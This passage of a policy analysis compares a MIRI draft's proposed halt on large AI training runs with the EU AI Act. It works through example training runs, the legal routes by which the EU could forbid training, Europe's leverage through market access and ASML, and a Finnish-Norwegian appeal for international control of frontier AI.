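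These reasons justify sparing universities forms meant for companies, but they are weaker reasons for exempting very large runs from a halt. Thieves could copy a research model as easily as a commercial one, and its owners could later use it for something other than research. A halt would have to cover research runs above the limit and allow exceptions case by case. This would restrict scientists much more than the Act does, although few universities could afford a run above even MIRI's limit.

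The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. A training ban added to the Act would contradict this exemption unless lawmakers narrowed it.

### Three training runs

The table applies both sets of rules to the same training runs to show how they differ. It assumes H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation and a company that plans to sell its model in the EU. No source works through these cases, so the results are inferences from the rules.

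| Training run | Chips and time | MIRI draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 for 145 days | Forbidden, at 5 times the limit | No notice; basic duties after release |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 for 87 days | Forbidden, at 30 times the limit | Notice; systemic-risk duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 145 days | Forbidden, at 500 times the limit | Notice; systemic-risk duties, with little chance of a rebuttal |

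The smallest run is about the size of the one that trained gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Both are above MIRI's limit of 10^24 and below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

A developer in this range does not have to tell the AI Office that it is training a model. If it then releases the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. Because a site with 1,000 chips is easy to miss from outside, a verifier enforcing MIRI's limit would badly need early notice of such runs, but the Act does not require it.

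Suppose the company settles its plans for the run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the day training starts. The run passes MIRI's limit on the third day. The company must notify the Commission by the fourteenth day, when the run is 16 per cent complete and already at almost five times MIRI's limit. The run passes the Act's threshold on the twenty-ninth day and finishes on the eighty-seventh.

The company could also argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The largest known run, for GPT-6 Astra, used about 30 times as much computation. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with actual or forecast test results. If the test results were poor, the company might avoid the systemic-risk duties, whereas under the MIRI draft they would make no difference.

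The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is more than half the size of the largest known run, so the company would be unlikely to rebut the presumption. Its systemic-risk duties would include evaluations, which *Recital 114* calls for "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The company could still finish training and, if it met its duties, sell the model. On 100,000 chips, the run would exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours.

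The Act better fits the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. Both prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25, which is also the Act's threshold. On training compute alone, they would require a licence for the two larger runs but not the smallest. The EU could turn its notification into a licence application without changing the threshold. Miotti and colleagues would still forbid the largest run, because its cluster of 100,000 H100s is about ten times faster than they allow.

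### Which law could forbid training

The EU could try to introduce a halt through a delegated act, a new prohibition in the AI Act, a separate regulation or an international treaty. This assessment of the four routes is an inference from the Act and the EU treaties, and the Court of Justice would have the final say on any EU law.

The Commission could not lawfully forbid training by a delegated act. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows such acts to change only "non-essential elements" of a law, and whether developers may train a model at all is essential. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act let the Commission adjust the thresholds, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII, but not turn a threshold for extra duties into a ban.

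The Commission could use a delegated act to receive earlier notice of smaller runs, but the Act limits how far it can lower the compute threshold. It would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP to be notified of every run that needs approval under the MIRI draft. Article 51 ties changes in the threshold to the state of the art, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer could convincingly argue in court that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP has no such capabilities.

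The Parliament and the Council could add a new prohibited practice to Article 5, but only by passing legislation. They recently added the ninth prohibition through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. It amended the Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market.

This route would bring higher fines. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €3.5 billion, compared with €1.5 billion under the rules for general-purpose models. Even the higher fine might not deter a developer as rich as Anthropic, which spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

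Article 5 prohibits selling, putting into service or using certain AI systems. Training a model is none of these, so lawmakers would have to widen Article 5 as well as narrow the exclusions in Article 2. They would also need to add a chip register and inspections. Writing a separate regulation would be simpler than making all these changes.

A separate regulation could lawfully forbid at least commercial training runs inside the EU. Its legal basis would be its weak point if lawmakers again relied on Article 114. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad EU ban on tobacco advertising because it went beyond what the internal market required. In 2004 the court upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip, because differing national rules were obstructing trade.

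Lawmakers could defend a ban on training models for sale in a similar way, since differing national limits would divide the market. They would find it harder to justify a ban on training models that nobody intends to sell. They would also have to show that the ban was proportionate and respected the freedom of science.

A member state that imposed a halt on its own could expect a legal challenge. According to its first recital, the Act prevents national restrictions on the development of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The government might reply that its ban applied to models rather than AI systems, or that it protected national security.

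The most complete legal route is a treaty together with an EU regulation. Only a treaty could bind the United States and China, and the EU would still need a regulation to apply the treaty to companies in Europe. Member states would probably have to join the treaty in their own right because of their powers over national security.

That could take years. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus in eight months, but the original Act took more than three years, from the full draft in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024, according to a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The EU could save time by drafting a regulation during the treaty talks.

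### Europe's leverage

Developers already accept EU rules in return for access to the EU market, and most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice. The EU could also bar all products of any company that broke the limit, wherever the training took place. EU law has a precedent for judging products by how they were made, because from December 2027 the EU will ban goods made with forced labour, including those made abroad.

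Such a ban would give a commercial developer a strong reason to comply, but it would also deprive European companies of AI tools that their competitors could still use. It would have much less effect on a government project, or on a company that valued being first to superintelligence more than its European sales.

Europe's other advantage is ASML, the sole maker of EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments should normally refuse transfers of chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, so it could do much to enforce such a rule. It could also restrict spare parts and maintenance for machines ASML has already sold.

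These controls would slow the production of new chips but would not switch off existing ones, and a cheater needs only 80 H100s to exceed MIRI's limit in a year. ASML therefore gives Europe more influence over who can add computing capacity in the long term than over who trains a model next month.

That influence could still give Europe a role in running a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that their Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands is an obvious candidate, although the paper does not name it. If it joined, Europe would help set the limits it had to enforce.

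### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

European leaders have so far supported slower development and international oversight, which are less drastic than a halt. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not stopping. Constantin adds that much of this has been law in the EU since August 2025. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also called for pacing frontier development and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries (*Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, Euronews, 2026).

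On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

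An institution that could verify what developers do might be useful for a halt, but it would need new powers before it could enforce one. The appeal does not propose a limit on training, a chip register or a right to inspect data centres, and capability thresholds would usually trigger a meeting only after somebody had trained a dangerous model.

The published list has signatories from 20 countries, as well as von der Leyen for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Only eight of the EU's 27 members are on the original list. They include Germany and the Netherlands but not France, home to the AI developer Mistral.

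Uuk reports that Virkkunen promised the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that talks were under way in the G7 and elsewhere. Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax".

In November, Finland and other governments joined researchers and leading AI companies in pledging to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

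The United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea are not on the September list. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced logic chips and memory. Other leaders can still sign the appeal. Its supporters could begin agreeing on standards and testing methods without those four governments, but would need their cooperation to track new chips or inspect most of the world's largest data centres.
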